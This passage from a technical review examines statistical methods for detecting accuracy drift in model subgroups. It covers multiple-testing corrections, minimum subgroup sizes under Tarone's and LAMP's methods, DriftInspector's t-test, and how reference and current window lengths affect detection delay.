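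Cherian and Candès also build a tolerance into the test. Among 6,781 defendants in COMPAS, they flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. Among African-American defendants, they mainly flagged the young. They also flagged nearly every other group of under-25s, which suggests that the score disadvantages young defendants in general.

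A tolerance would also be useful in drift detection, because even a trivial change becomes statistically significant in a large enough subgroup. To test for a loss of more than five percentage points, a monitor would subtract 0.05 from the drop in accuracy before dividing by the standard error. In the earlier example, where accuracy fell from 180 right out of 200 to 48 out of 80, this lowers t from 5.2 to 4.3, below the alarm threshold.

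### Flagging groups without resampling

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bootstrap with a calculation on the original records. To test whether a group's error rate could be 10%, the method weights the records as evenly as possible while making the group's weighted error rate exactly 10%. The more uneven the weights have to be, the stronger the evidence against a 10% error rate. In large samples, the unevenness follows a chi-squared distribution, so it can be converted into a p-value. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then uses the p-values to select which groups to flag.

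The new method can be much faster than the bootstrap, though the reported times are for testing all groups jointly, not for flagging. In simulations with ten groups and 4,000 records, the bootstrap took 50 minutes, the exact version of the new method took 28 minutes, and a simplified version took about two seconds. Their 95% confidence regions contained the true values in 92.9%, 94.2% and 92.6% of trials, respectively. The simplified version was no more accurate than the bootstrap with 4,000 records, but it reached 94.9% with 8,000.

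Using it on thousands of itemsets is harder. The joint test requires that no group's result can be worked out from the others. A list with women, men and the whole population breaks this rule in a test for equal error rates, because the results for women and men add up to the result for everyone. The flagging method avoids this problem by testing groups separately, but Tang and colleagues prove their limit on false flags only for groups that don't overlap, and their simulation of false flags had two groups. Since right-or-wrong outcomes satisfy the condition that Cherian and Candès identified, the flagging method might well work for overlapping subgroups too, but nobody seems to have tested it on a list as long as DriftInspector's.

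The two methods can also flag different groups in the same data. Both teams searched COMPAS for groups with a low positive predictive value, which is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffended. Cherian and Candès flagged women, women under 25 and Caucasian women under 25. Tang and colleagues flagged women under 25 and Caucasians over 45. Tang and colleagues used a tolerance of one percentage point, while Cherian and Candès used five, so the different results aren't evidence of an error in either method.

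### Choosing the subgroups beforehand

All these corrections assume that the analyst counts every test. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), whose *meval* toolbox checks medical imaging models, warn against looking at the results first and then testing only the subgroups that look bad, which they call HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). An engineer would make the same mistake by running an ordinary 5% test on the top subgroup in DriftInspector's ranking, because the largest of 192,099 chance differences will nearly always be significant at that level.

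Meval's users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes per group before the analysis. The toolbox then tests each subgroup against a single comparison group, whose members differ from it on every attribute, and applies Holm's correction. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are 25 or over and not female. Using one comparison group per subgroup keeps the number of tests equal to the number of subgroups. Comparing every pair would take about 18 billion tests for a list of subgroups as long as Adult's. But the comparison leaves out young men and older women, so it can't show whether age or sex explains a difference. A drift monitor doesn't need such a comparison group, because it compares each subgroup with its own past.

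DriftInspector also fixes its list of subgroups before deployment, so the hypotheses don't depend on the results. But a shorter list would make it more sensitive. If a hospital named 50 subgroups in advance, the Bonferroni limit for t would be 3.29 instead of 5.15, and the monitor could detect the same drop in accuracy with about 40% as many records. However, the hospital might name the wrong subgroups. Before the company's automated messages appeared in the Enron archive, hardly anyone would have thought to monitor emails containing the word "schedule".

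Splitting the data lets a monitor search widely and still use a low limit. Hanhijärvi and colleagues describe this approach for association rules, using one half of the data to generate hypotheses and the other half to test them. A monitor could take the ten highest-ranked subgroups from one current window and test only those on the next window's records. With ten tests, the Bonferroni limit is 2.81. The monitor would have to wait for the new labels before testing, and the test would not confirm a drift that lasts for only one window.

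## When is a subgroup too small to test?

The fewer subgroups a monitor tests, the milder its correction for false alarms can be. Some subgroups have so few records that even the most extreme result wouldn't be significant, so a monitor can leave them out of the correction without risking more false alarms. R. E. Tarone pointed this out for tests based on counts. Data miners have since used the idea to calculate a support threshold from the data instead of choosing one by judgement.

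### The smallest p-value a test can reach

Suppose ten of 20 patients have a disease, and four of the 20 carry a certain combination of genes. If the genes have nothing to do with the disease, any four of the 20 patients are equally likely to be the carriers. There are C(20, 4) = 4,845 ways to choose them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. In 210 of these, all four carriers are ill. Fisher's exact test gets its p-value by counting this way, so its one-sided p-value can't be lower than 210/4,845, or 0.043.

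Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, use the same counts to show how correcting for multiple tests can make a hypothesis untestable. A single test at the 5% level could find these genes significant. With two tests, the Bonferroni limit is 0.025, which no possible result could pass. The untestable hypothesis can't cause a false alarm, so leaving it out of the correction doesn't raise the family-wise error rate.

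In general, if n of N records are positive and an itemset covers x records, with x no larger than n, the smallest p-value is

C(n, x) / C(N, x).

This falls as x grows, so the untestable itemsets are the rare ones.

### How LAMP finds a support threshold

The number of testable itemsets depends on the corrected limit, and that limit depends on the number of testable itemsets. The LAMP algorithm ("limitless arity multiple-testing procedure") resolves this circularity by lowering a support threshold one record at a time. *A Fast Method of Statistical Assessment for Combinatorial Hypotheses* (Minato, Uno and colleagues, 2014) explains the procedure. Here are its steps on an invented dataset of 40 records, 20 of them positive.

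| Support, in records | Smallest p-value | Most itemsets the correction allows | Itemsets with at least this support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00022 | 229 | 14 |
| 9 | 0.00061 | 81 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.0016 | 30 | 28 |
| 7 | 0.0042 | 12 | 41 |

The third column is 0.05 divided by the smallest p-value, which gives the maximum number of itemsets the correction allows. At a support of eight records, there are 28 itemsets and the maximum is 30. At seven, there are 41 itemsets but the maximum is only 12, so the search stops and the threshold is eight. LAMP then tests the 28 itemsets at a p-value limit of 0.05/28, or 0.0018. If the data contained 500 itemsets in all, an ordinary Bonferroni correction would set the limit at 0.0001.

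LAMP also counts itemsets as one hypothesis when they cover exactly the same records. A drift monitor could do the same when itemsets cover the same records in both windows.

The original LAMP program mined the data again at each threshold, which Minato and colleagues say could take more than a thousand runs and a day or more of computing. Their version starts with a threshold of one record and mines only once. When it has found too many itemsets for the current threshold, it raises the threshold, discards the itemsets that are now too rare and continues from the same point. It was 10 to 100 times as fast as the original. Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues also search upwards from a low threshold in *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014), and report a speed-up of about 100 times on graphs such as chemical structures.

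A weakness of Tarone's method, noted by Zhu and Guo (2017), is that a result can be significant at a strict level but not at a more lenient one. In the invented dataset, at an overall level of 17%, the method corrects for 28 itemsets, so the p-value limit is 0.0061. At 17.1%, the itemsets with seven records also become testable, which raises the count to 41 and lowers the limit to 0.0042. A p-value of 0.005 is therefore significant at 17% but not at 17.1%.

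### Faster permutation methods

LAMP still treats overlapping itemsets as separate tests. Reshuffling the labels accounts for the overlap, but a reliable threshold may take 10,000 shuffles, and mining the data for each one is slow. The method in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) mines the data only once. As it finds each itemset, it calculates the itemset's p-value in all 10,000 shuffles and keeps the smallest p-value found so far for each shuffle. It skips untestable itemsets, which can't affect the final threshold. The program was roughly 1,000 times as fast as an earlier one, FastWY, in six of 20 tests. In six others, FastWY ran out of memory.

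The method in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) needs only about ten resampled datasets. It averages the largest chance deviation from each and adds a margin that provably keeps the family-wise error rate below 5%. On the hardest datasets, one of which has 11 million records, the method took five days. Pellegrina and Vandin estimate that 1,000 permutations would have taken about a year and a half. The margin makes the method somewhat stricter than the permutation method. On two of the six datasets where both finished, it confirmed more than 70% but not all of the 10,000 top subgroups, while the permutation method confirmed them all.

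### Thirteen records per window

These methods look for itemsets linked to a label such as ill or healthy. The equivalent test for drift checks whether wrong answers within a subgroup are linked to the current window.

Take a subgroup with m records in each window, and suppose the model was right about all of them in the reference window and wrong about all of them in the current one. If nothing had changed, any m of the 2m records would be equally likely to be the wrong ones. Only one choice puts them all in the current window, so Fisher's one-sided p-value is

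1 / C(2m, m).

For the 192,099 subgroups of the Adult dataset, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/192,099, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. With 12 records per window, the smallest possible p-value is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the limit. With 13 it is 9.6 × 10⁻⁸. A subgroup therefore needs at least 13 records in each window to reach significance. A two-sided test doubles the p-value but still requires 13.

The minimum number of records is different if the windows have different sizes. Suppose the model was right about all 200 of a subgroup's reference records and wrong about all four of its records in the current window. The p-value is then 1/C(204, 4), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, so four current records are enough.

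DriftInspector's windows held about 4,070 Adult records each, so 13 records are a support of 0.32%. More than 192,099 subgroups would meet a threshold that low, and correcting for all of them could raise the minimum above 13 records. At 15 records per window, the ceiling of 2^14/s limits Adult to 4.4 million frequent subgroups, and a subgroup of that size could still reach significance after a correction for up to 7.8 million. A search like LAMP's, using this smallest p-value, would therefore settle on 13, 14 or 15 records per window. DriftInspector's threshold of 1%, about 41 records, is roughly three times as high.

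### Errors count as well as size

In LAMP's setting, the number of positive records is the same for every itemset, so the smallest possible p-value depends only on support. In drift monitoring, it also depends on the number of errors, which varies by subgroup. With m records per window and e errors across both windows, where e is at most m, the smallest possible p-value is C(m, e)/C(2m, e). A subgroup with 41 records per window needs at least 19 errors among its 82 records to get below the Adult limit, even if all the errors are in the current window.

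This also breaks the rule that lets LAMP abandon a branch of the search. Ten errors in a subgroup with 40 records per window can't give a p-value below 0.0005, but a narrower subgroup with the same ten errors and only ten records per window can have a p-value as low as 0.000005. A smaller subgroup can therefore be testable when the larger one isn't. Llinares-López, Papaxanthos and colleagues (2015), in *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data*, met a similar problem when adjusting for factors such as age group. They drop a branch only if no narrower itemset in it could reach significance.

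Tarone's argument is valid only if the count of testable subgroups depends on totals that the test holds fixed. The 13-record calculation fixes the subgroup's number of records in each window and its total number of errors, leaving only which records are wrong to chance. Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility*, search Adult for groups linked to high incomes and treat the number of high earners as fixed because the dataset is given beforehand. Pellegrina and Vandin call this conditional testing. Their method can also do unconditional testing, which accounts for how these totals would differ in a new sample but requires a larger deviation for significance.

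When subgroups overlap, it is harder to hold all their counts in each window fixed at once. Reshuffling records between the windows preserves a subgroup's total records and total errors, but changes how many of its records are in each window. Over every possible split, the subgroup's p-value is at least 1/C(x, e), where x is its total records and e is its total errors. For 82 records, five errors are enough to bring this bound below the Adult limit, so it excludes few subgroups. A simpler rule uses only the total number of records, because no subgroup with fewer than 25 can have a p-value below the limit, however its errors are distributed.

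### Seven records can set off an alarm

DriftInspector doesn't use Fisher's test. For a subgroup that goes from all right to all wrong, with m records per window, its formula reduces to

t = m × √((m + 3) / (2(m + 1))).

The t-statistic is 4.8 with six records and 5.5 with seven, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 5. But the exact p-value for seven records is 1/C(14, 7), or about 0.0003, more than 1,000 times the Bonferroni limit for Adult.

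This is because DriftInspector estimates the variance separately in each window, and this estimate is small when the answers are all correct or all wrong. If nothing had changed, the model's accuracy in both windows would probably be around 50%, where the variance is highest. With that variance, the difference is only 3.7 standard errors.

The normal approximation improves as subgroups grow. The table compares the exact one-sided p-value for t with the one from a normal distribution. The second and third rows use the approximate size of a 1% subgroup in the Adult and CelebA tests.

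| Records per window | Right answers, reference and current | t | Normal p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 and 0 | 5.5 | 0.00000002 | 0.0003 |
| 41 | 35 and 15 | 5.1 | 0.0000002 | 0.000005 |
| 171 | 145 and 105 | 5.0 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000007 |

The exact p-value is nearly 20,000 times the one from the normal approximation for seven records, 27 times for 41 and three times for 171. A support threshold therefore also excludes the subgroups for which the approximation behind t is least accurate. Even at 41 records, the drop in the table triggers DriftInspector's alarm but is not significant under Fisher's test at the Bonferroni limit. It would be significant only if the model were right about 12 or fewer of the 41 current records, instead of 15.

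Most alarms from small subgroups could still be real. The main danger is tiny subgroups where the model does little better than guessing. The exact p-value of 0.0003 is calculated given that half of the 14 answers were wrong, which is rare for a good model. The chance of seven right answers followed by seven wrong ones is about one in two million if the model's true accuracy is 85% throughout, and one in 16,000 if it is 50%.

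With 1,000 records per window, a 1% support threshold allows subgroups of about ten records. These are large enough to set off an alarm but too small to pass the exact test. Also requiring a minimum number of subgroup records in each window would exclude them.

### Testable subgroups may still be hard to check

With 13 records per window, a significant result is possible but unlikely. The model has to be right about all 13 records in one window and wrong about all 13 in the other, since a single exception raises the p-value above the limit. If its true accuracy fell from 95% to 5%, this would happen in about 26% of comparisons. If it fell from 95% to 30%, still a large drop, this would happen in about one comparison in 200.

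A clinical study shows how quickly records become scarce as subgroups get narrower. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, looking for subgroups where one model ranked patients by risk much better than the other. The study measured disagreement between models rather than drift, but drift detection can have the same shortage of records. The test data had 50,650 patients, and the analysis covered 158 subgroups chosen in advance.

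Adu Bonsu could calculate a required sample size for 156 subgroups, and only 57 of them had enough data to detect a meaningful difference reliably. The share with enough data was 75.0% for subgroups defined by one attribute, 31.3% for two attributes and zero for three.

The study scored each subgroup with an index that combines the gap between the models with the subgroup's death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over scored highest, at 0.307, but because there were only 581 of them, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.218 to 0.397. All 3,386 heart patients together scored 0.193, with an interval from 0.163 to 0.223, and were the only subgroup with both a clear gap and enough data. The 4,106 patients under 40 with no recorded chronic conditions were still too few for a reliable result, probably because few of them died.

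Adu Bonsu's simulations also show how unreliable approximate tests are in small subgroups. With 25 patients and no real difference between the models, the procedure reported a difference in 60.6% of trials, while the approximate formula predicted 29.2%. The two rates were much closer with about 200 patients or more. Subgroup rankings were also unstable, with almost no correlation (0.03) between the order by index in the test data and the order by size of the gap in separate validation data.

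## How do the reference and current windows affect the time to detection?

A subgroup with too few records in one month's data may have enough in a year's. Longer windows can therefore help with small subgroups, but they can also delay detection. The detection delay is the time, or the number of records, between the start of a drift and the alarm. It depends on the size of the drop in accuracy, the subgroup's support and the lengths of the reference and current windows.

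### How many records an alarm takes

If the model's true accuracy is p, a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of p(1 − p), and the accuracy measured on n records has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Suppose accuracy in a subgroup drops from p to q. Each window holds n of the subgroup's records, and those in the current window all come from after the change. Apart from the extra right and wrong answers that DriftInspector adds to each window, its t statistic is then about

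t = (p − q) / √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n).

Setting t equal to the alarm threshold, h, and solving for n gives

n = h² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)².

For a drop from 90% to 60%, the two variances are 0.09 and 0.24. With DriftInspector's threshold of 5, each window needs 25 × 0.33 / 0.09, or about 92, records. The extra answers raise this to about 95.

With 92 records, the alarm has about a 50% chance of going off, because the measured drop will be smaller than the true one about half the time. The standard deviation of t is about 1, so for an 80% chance of an alarm, the expected t has to be 0.84 above the threshold. Replacing 5 with 5.84 in the formula gives about 125 records.

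| Drop from 90% | Subgroup records per window, even chance | Subgroup records per window, 80% chance | All records per window at 1% support, even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 33 | 45 | 3,300 |
| 30 points | 92 | 125 | 9,200 |
| 20 points | 188 | 256 | 18,800 |
| 10 points | 625 | 853 | 62,500 |
| 5 points | 2,175 | 2,969 | 217,500 |

Small drops take so many records to detect because the drop is squared in the formula. To have a 50% chance of detecting a ten-point drop in a subgroup with 1% support, each window would have to be larger than the whole Adult dataset.

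A subgroup's share of the records can change after deployment. Giobergia and colleagues note that a subgroup may fall below the support threshold in the current window. If its share halves, collecting the same number of records from that subgroup takes twice as long.

### The delay for one subgroup and for the whole population

A subgroup with support s makes up a fraction s of the incoming records, so collecting n records from the subgroup takes about n/s incoming records. If the reference window is already full, the delay in detecting a sudden drop is also about n/s records.

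A global detector can use every record, but it has to detect a smaller drop. By the dilution formula, a drop of d in a subgroup that makes up a share s of the records lowers overall accuracy by s × d. The number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the drop, so the delay is proportional to 1/s². Halving the subgroup's share doubles the delay of a subgroup test and roughly quadruples that of a global test.

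The next table compares the two when accuracy drops from 90% to 60% in one subgroup and stays at 90% for everyone else. The global test has a threshold of 3 instead of 5 because a single test needs no correction for thousands of others. The figures are for a 50% chance of an alarm and are rounded to two digits.

| Support of the subgroup | Records per window, subgroup test | Records per window, global test |
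|---|---|---|
| 25% | 370 | 380 |
| 10% | 920 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 7,700 |
| 2% | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 1% | 9,200 | 180,000 |

If a service receives 1,000 labelled records a day, the subgroup test takes about nine days to detect the drop at 1% support, while the global test takes about six months. For subgroups with more than about a quarter of the population, the global test is faster because its threshold is lower. Adding a separate global test with a lower threshold to DriftInspector would therefore detect widespread drifts sooner, but it would also cause some extra false alarms.

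### A longer reference window

A long reference window doesn't delay detection, because its records come from before the drift. If the two windows hold different numbers of subgroup records, each window's variance is divided by that window's number of records. The requirements for detecting the drop from 90% to 60% are as follows.

| Subgroup records in the reference window | Subgroup records needed in the current window |
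|---|---|
| 30 | 400 |
| 50 | 134 |
| 92 | 92 |
| 200 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 69 |
| unlimited | 67 |

With 25 or fewer records in the reference window, no current window is long enough to detect the change, because the old accuracy is too uncertain. Increasing the reference window from 30 to 92 records reduces the delay by more than three quarters. Beyond a few hundred records, enlarging it further reduces the delay only slightly, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the current window.

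The reference records should not come from the model's training data. Models usually perform better on the records they were trained on, so ordinary performance on new records would look like a drop. A very long reference window may also include a period when the model behaved differently, which makes the window's average a poor description of normal performance.

### A longer current window

With an unlimited reference, 67 records from after the change are enough for an even chance of an alarm if the current window contains nothing else. Suppose instead that the window holds 400 of the subgroup's records. When 67 new ones have arrived, it still contains 333 old ones, so its measured accuracy has fallen only from 90% to about 85%, and the expected t is 2.8. The expected t reaches 5 when about 134 records, a third of the window, come from after the change. The delay is twice the minimum because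 the monitor averages old records with new ones.

But the longer window can detect smaller drops and does better when accuracy declines slowly. The table's last two columns show how many subgroup records arrive between the start of the drift and when the expected t reaches 5. In the slow decline, accuracy falls by three percentage points per 100 subgroup records.

| Subgroup records in the current window | Smallest detectable drop | Delay after a sudden 30-point drop | Delay in a slow decline |
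|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 30 points | 67 | 1,030 |
| 100 | 24 points | 79 | 840 |
| 200 | 15 points | 103 | 610 |
| 400 | 10 points | 134 | 530 |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 193 | 620 |

No single window length is best for both sudden and gradual drift. The shortest window detects a sudden drop fastest. It is the slowest to detect a gradual decline, because it triggers an alarm only after accuracy has fallen by 30 points. A window of 400 records triggers one after a decline of about 16 points. With 1,000 records the delay increases again, because the window still contains many records from before the decline.

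Published advice on windows is consistent with this calculation. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, large windows may miss rapid drifts and small ones may miss gradual changes. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives the same rule and notes that most detectors leave the window size to the user.

Very short windows can make all but extreme changes undetectable. In the DriftInspector comparison, Giobergia and colleagues used KSWIN to compare the latest 30 results with 30 earlier ones, at a significance level of 0.005. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* gives a formula for the detection threshold, which here is √(−ln(0.005)/30), or 0.42. If each result is recorded as right or wrong, overall accuracy must therefore change by about 42 percentage points to be detected. KSWIN still raised false alarms in many runs, probably because it repeats the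 test after each prediction and so has thousands of chances to find an unusual group of 30.

The best window length also depends on what the monitor measures. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) reports detection delays for several window sizes in a crowd simulation, with five runs per setting. Averages had the shortest delays at every window size. A statistic that compares whole distributions was slower with windows of 20 time steps or fewer, and became faster and more stable from about 40. The researchers chose 50. Accuracy is an average, so it should be among the easier quantities to track with short windows, but the simulation's time steps can't be converted into a number of subgroup records.

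Old records slow adaptation less when a model tracks extreme values. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tests a predictor of unusually strong radio interference. When interference increased, most of the extreme values in a window came from after the change, so the predictor adapted quickly even when the window held many older samples. Accuracy doesn't have this advantage, because old and new records count equally.

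### Fixed and sliding references

*Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) describes the standard arrangement of two windows. The reference window holds the first records after the last detected change and stays fixed. The current window starts after it and moves forward one record at a time. After each step, the algorithm measures the distance between the windows. If the distance is above a limit, the algorithm reports a change, clears both windows and starts again from that point.

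The alternative is a sliding reference, such as the month before the current one, but this can hide a slow decline. Suppose each window contains 100 of a subgroup's records and accuracy falls by three points from one window to the next. A sliding reference measures only that three-point difference, so the expected t stays below 0.7 however far accuracy falls. With a fixed reference the differences add up, and the expected t passes 5 in the tenth window, when accuracy has dropped by 30 points.

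A sliding reference window can detect a sudden drop only for a limited time. The difference between the reference and current windows is largest when the boundary between them coincides with the drop. One window length later, both contain only records from after the drop, so they look alike, and an alarm that hasn't gone off by then probably never will.

Clearing the windows after an alarm also means that the monitor must wait for them to fill again, which takes about 18,400 new records with 92 subgroup records per window and a support of 1%. More importantly, if no one has repaired the model, the new reference will contain its poor results, and the monitor will treat them as normal. Kifer and colleagues designed their method to find changes in data, and clearing the windows makes sense for that purpose. For a deployed model, the developers should choose a new reference only after fixing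 the problem or deciding to accept it.

Kifer and colleagues run several pairs of windows of different lengths side by side, so they don't have to choose one length. Small windows catch large, sudden changes, and large windows catch smaller ones that last longer. A subgroup monitor could do this with little extra computation, because it can add up the same batch totals over different periods. Three pairs would triple the number of tests. For the 192,099 subgroups of Adult, this would raise the Bonferroni limit for t from 5.15 to about 5.35, which requires only about 8% more records. Other detectors avoid fixed windows by accumulating evidence from one record to the next.

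### Seasons

Some changes come back every year. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* gives the example of holiday shopping. A monitor with a fixed reference from the summer might raise an alarm every December, even if the model performs as well as it did the previous December. One with a sliding reference might raise one alarm when the season starts and another when it ends.

A reference window that covers a whole year only partly corrects for seasonal variation. If accuracy is normally 80% in the three winter months and 90% in the other nine, the yearly average is 87.5%. Accuracy in every winter window will look 7.5 points too low, and a long enough window will make this difference statistically significant. In the other nine months, accuracy will normally be 2.5 points above the yearly average, which can hide the start of a real decline.

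Comparing each winter with the previous one removes the seasonal difference, but the reference contains only a quarter of the year's records, so a small subgroup may have too few. The first year has no earlier winter to compare with, and the reference will already include part of any decline that began before the previous winter.

### Windows that adjust their own length

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, developed ADWIN so that users wouldn't have to guess how quickly changes happen. ADWIN keeps recent results in one window and compares the averages of the older and newer parts at different split points. If the averages differ enough, it signals a change and drops old results. The window therefore grows while performance is stable and shrinks after a change.

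For parts with n₀ and n₁ results, the averages have to differ by more than

√((1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4W/δ) / 2),

where W is the length of the whole window and δ controls how easily the alarm goes off. (*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* writes this limit using the harmonic mean of the two lengths. Taken literally, that would make it too low by a factor of √2, because Hoeffding's inequality requires half the harmonic mean.)

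Suppose a separate copy of ADWIN monitors one subgroup, with 10,000 results in its window and a δ of 0.001, the value Giobergia and colleagues used. It needs about 100 new results to detect a drop of 30 points and about 970 to detect a drop of ten points. A t-test with a threshold of 5 and an unlimited reference needs 67 results for the larger drop and 400 for the smaller, but only if the length of its current window is right for each drop, whereas ADWIN detects both with the same settings. ADWIN needs more results partly because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variance, while the t-test uses the variance in the data.

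A δ of 0.001 also doesn't correct for testing thousands of subgroups. If δ were 5% divided by the 192,099 subgroups of Adult, detecting a 30-point drop would require about 145 results rather than 100.

*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* uses a related method, an anchored window that starts at the latest detected change. The window is short just after the change and then grows, so the user doesn't have to match its length to an unknown speed of drift. In one scenario, a fixed window of 2,000 samples covered the actual interference well but used more resources than the adaptive method (1.43 compared with 1.23).

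An anchored window depends on the detector detecting the change that should reset it. In some of the test runs, the first accepted alarm came only when another source of interference joined, 5,000 samples after the change. The delays therefore fell into two separate groups, and an average would have described neither. Published average delays can be misleading in the same way if they combine quick detections with runs in which the detector missed the drift and reacted to something else.

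### Can any choice of windows be right?

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that the choice of windows partly creates the drift a detector finds. In their example, the average of a measurement rises in small steps from 0 to about 10 over 100 time units. Splitting this period in the middle gives two windows whose averages differ by about 5, half the real change. With an earlier split, the first window describes the old state more accurately but the second includes more intermediate values, and a later split does the opposite.

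A fixed reference from before deployment avoids part of this problem, because developers can check that the model worked well during that period. But the current window still averages over all the data in it. An alarm is good evidence that the two windows differ, but it doesn't show when performance began to fall.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also question whether detecting drift helps in deciding when to retrain a model. They compared methods on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. A random forest retrained at regular intervals on all past data, without a drift detector, had a median rank of 3 for accuracy. The best method with built-in drift detection had a median rank of 2, and simpler models with added detectors ranked between 9 and 16. The leading online methods lost accuracy on most of the streams when they could update only as often as the random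 forest.

This is a strong argument for regular retraining where labels are plentiful, but a weaker one against subgroup monitoring, because the study measured only overall accuracy. Retraining on all past data could even prolong a failure in a subgroup, since the subgroup's old records would outnumber its new ones for a long time. Gower-Winter and colleagues want research to move from asking when drift happens to asking where and how, and a list of affected subgroups at least shows where it happens.

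Frequent retraining makes monitoring harder. Each new model needs a new reference, because the old model's accuracy is no longer the right comparison. If developers retrain after every 5,000 records, a 1% subgroup will contribute only about 50 records per version, too few to detect a 30-point drop in accuracy reliably. Developers can build the reference by running the new model on older labelled records kept out of its training, but the current window has to start again with each version.

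### Waiting for labels

The formulas count labelled records, so the wait for labels adds to the detection time. If a 1% subgroup needs nine days of data and labels take 30 days, the alarm comes about 39 days after the drop. A shorter window can reduce only the nine days. When labels take much longer than the window, developers may as well use a longer window, which adds little to the total delay and detects smaller drops.

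If only some records get a label, the delay grows in inverse proportion to the fraction labelled. With labels for one record in ten, collecting 92 labelled records from a 1% subgroup takes about 92,000 records instead of 9,200. Where people assign the labels, they can concentrate on members of small subgroups. This saves labelling work and can bring the wait back to 9,200 records, but no lower, because labelling doesn't change how often members of the subgroup arrive.

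Labels that arrive at different speeds can also bias the current window. A hospital learns of a readmission the day it happens, but it can't confirm that a patient has avoided readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over. Among patients discharged in the past 30 days, the only labelled ones are therefore those who came back. If the model is less accurate on these patients, its accuracy will seem to have dropped. A monitor can avoid this by leaving out all patients discharged less than 30 days ago, including those with a label.

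### The past or a fixed standard

A monitor can also compare current performance with a required minimum, without using a reference window. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this test and one that checks whether performance has fallen from its level before deployment by more than a tolerated amount. The paper cites a review that found post-deployment monitoring plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

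The tests can disagree about the same subgroup. Suppose the standard is 80% accuracy and the tolerated drop is ten points.

| Accuracy before deployment | Accuracy now | Fallen by more than 10 points? | Below 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | yes | no |
| 90% | 60% | yes | yes |
| 82% | 78% | no | yes |
| 70% | 70% | no | yes |

The last subgroup has had no drift, but the model performs badly on it. DriftInspector would never report this subgroup because it detects only changes. The first subgroup still meets the standard, but its 13-point drop suggests that something has gone wrong and may get worse. A hospital would want to know about both, so it makes sense to run the two tests together.

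The fixed standard needs fewer records than the comparison with the past when the reference window is short. For the subgroup that falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy is 20 points beyond the limit in both tests. With a threshold of 5, the fixed standard needs 25 × 0.24 / 0.04 = 150 records, while the comparison with the past needs 25 × 0.33 / 0.04, or about 206, in each window. With a very long reference window, the comparison with the past also needs only 150 records in the current window.

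Dolin and colleagues assume that the data don't change within a window, which isn't true during a gradual decline. They say that detecting slow declines in particular patient subgroups from limited data is an open problem. They suggest adaptive windows and labelling the most informative records as promising approaches, but don't test them.

### DriftInspector's own window tests

The main DriftInspector experiments used five batches per window, and the published paper reports that the results are stable for larger and smaller batches. A preprint version contains two more tests.

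In the first, Giobergia and colleagues varied the window length and measured how well DriftInspector ranked the affected subgroups on Adult and CelebA. Even with short windows, the rankings were much better than random. Longer windows improved them slightly, but there was little further gain after five batches, so the researchers chose that length. They add that the right length depends on the batch size and the speed of the drift.

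However, a good ranking doesn't guarantee an alarm. Five Adult batches contain about 41 records from a subgroup with 1% support. By the formula for n, the subgroup's accuracy would have to fall by about 45 points from 90% for an even chance of reaching a t of 5. With ten batches, a drop of 32 points would be enough, so longer windows keep improving detection after the ranking has levelled off. A single batch would hold about eight of the subgroup's records, fewer than the 13 that an exact test needs.

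In the second test, the reference window stayed on the first five of the 30 batches while the current window moved through the rest. The alarm signal lagged behind the drift. Giobergia and colleagues call this lag "inertia" and attribute it partly to the window size. They show it in a plot but don't report an average delay.

The formula can be used to estimate the lag roughly. Suppose a 1% subgroup in Adult has an accuracy of 90%, and its share of flipped labels rises by ten percentage points per batch, starting in batch 11. Flipping every label would lower accuracy from 90% to 10%, so a 45-point drop requires flipping about 57% of the labels in the current window. The average share of flipped labels is 50% for batches 13 to 17 and 60% for batches 14 to 18. The expected t therefore passes 5 in batch 18, the eighth batch with drift, after about 6,500 records. If all the labels had flipped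 at once, the expected t would have passed 5 after three batches.

All of these tests used shuffled data with a permanent drift. A temporary drift can end before the current window contains enough drifted records to detect it. With windows of 41 subgroup records, even a total reversal of the labels would probably go undetected if it lasted only two batches.

### Choosing the support threshold and the window length together

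The smallest subgroup a monitor tracks has about s × W records in a window of W records. This number has to be at least n, so

s ≥ n / W.

Developers can start from the smallest drop they need to detect and the longest delay they can accept. The drop determines n, while the delay and the arrival rate of labelled records together determine W. The next table gives the lowest useful support threshold for an 80% chance of an alarm at t = 5, with windows of equal length and a starting accuracy of 90%.

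| Records per window | 30-point drop | 20-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,070 (Adult tests) | 3.1% | 6.3% | 21% |
| 17,100 (CelebA tests) | 0.7% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
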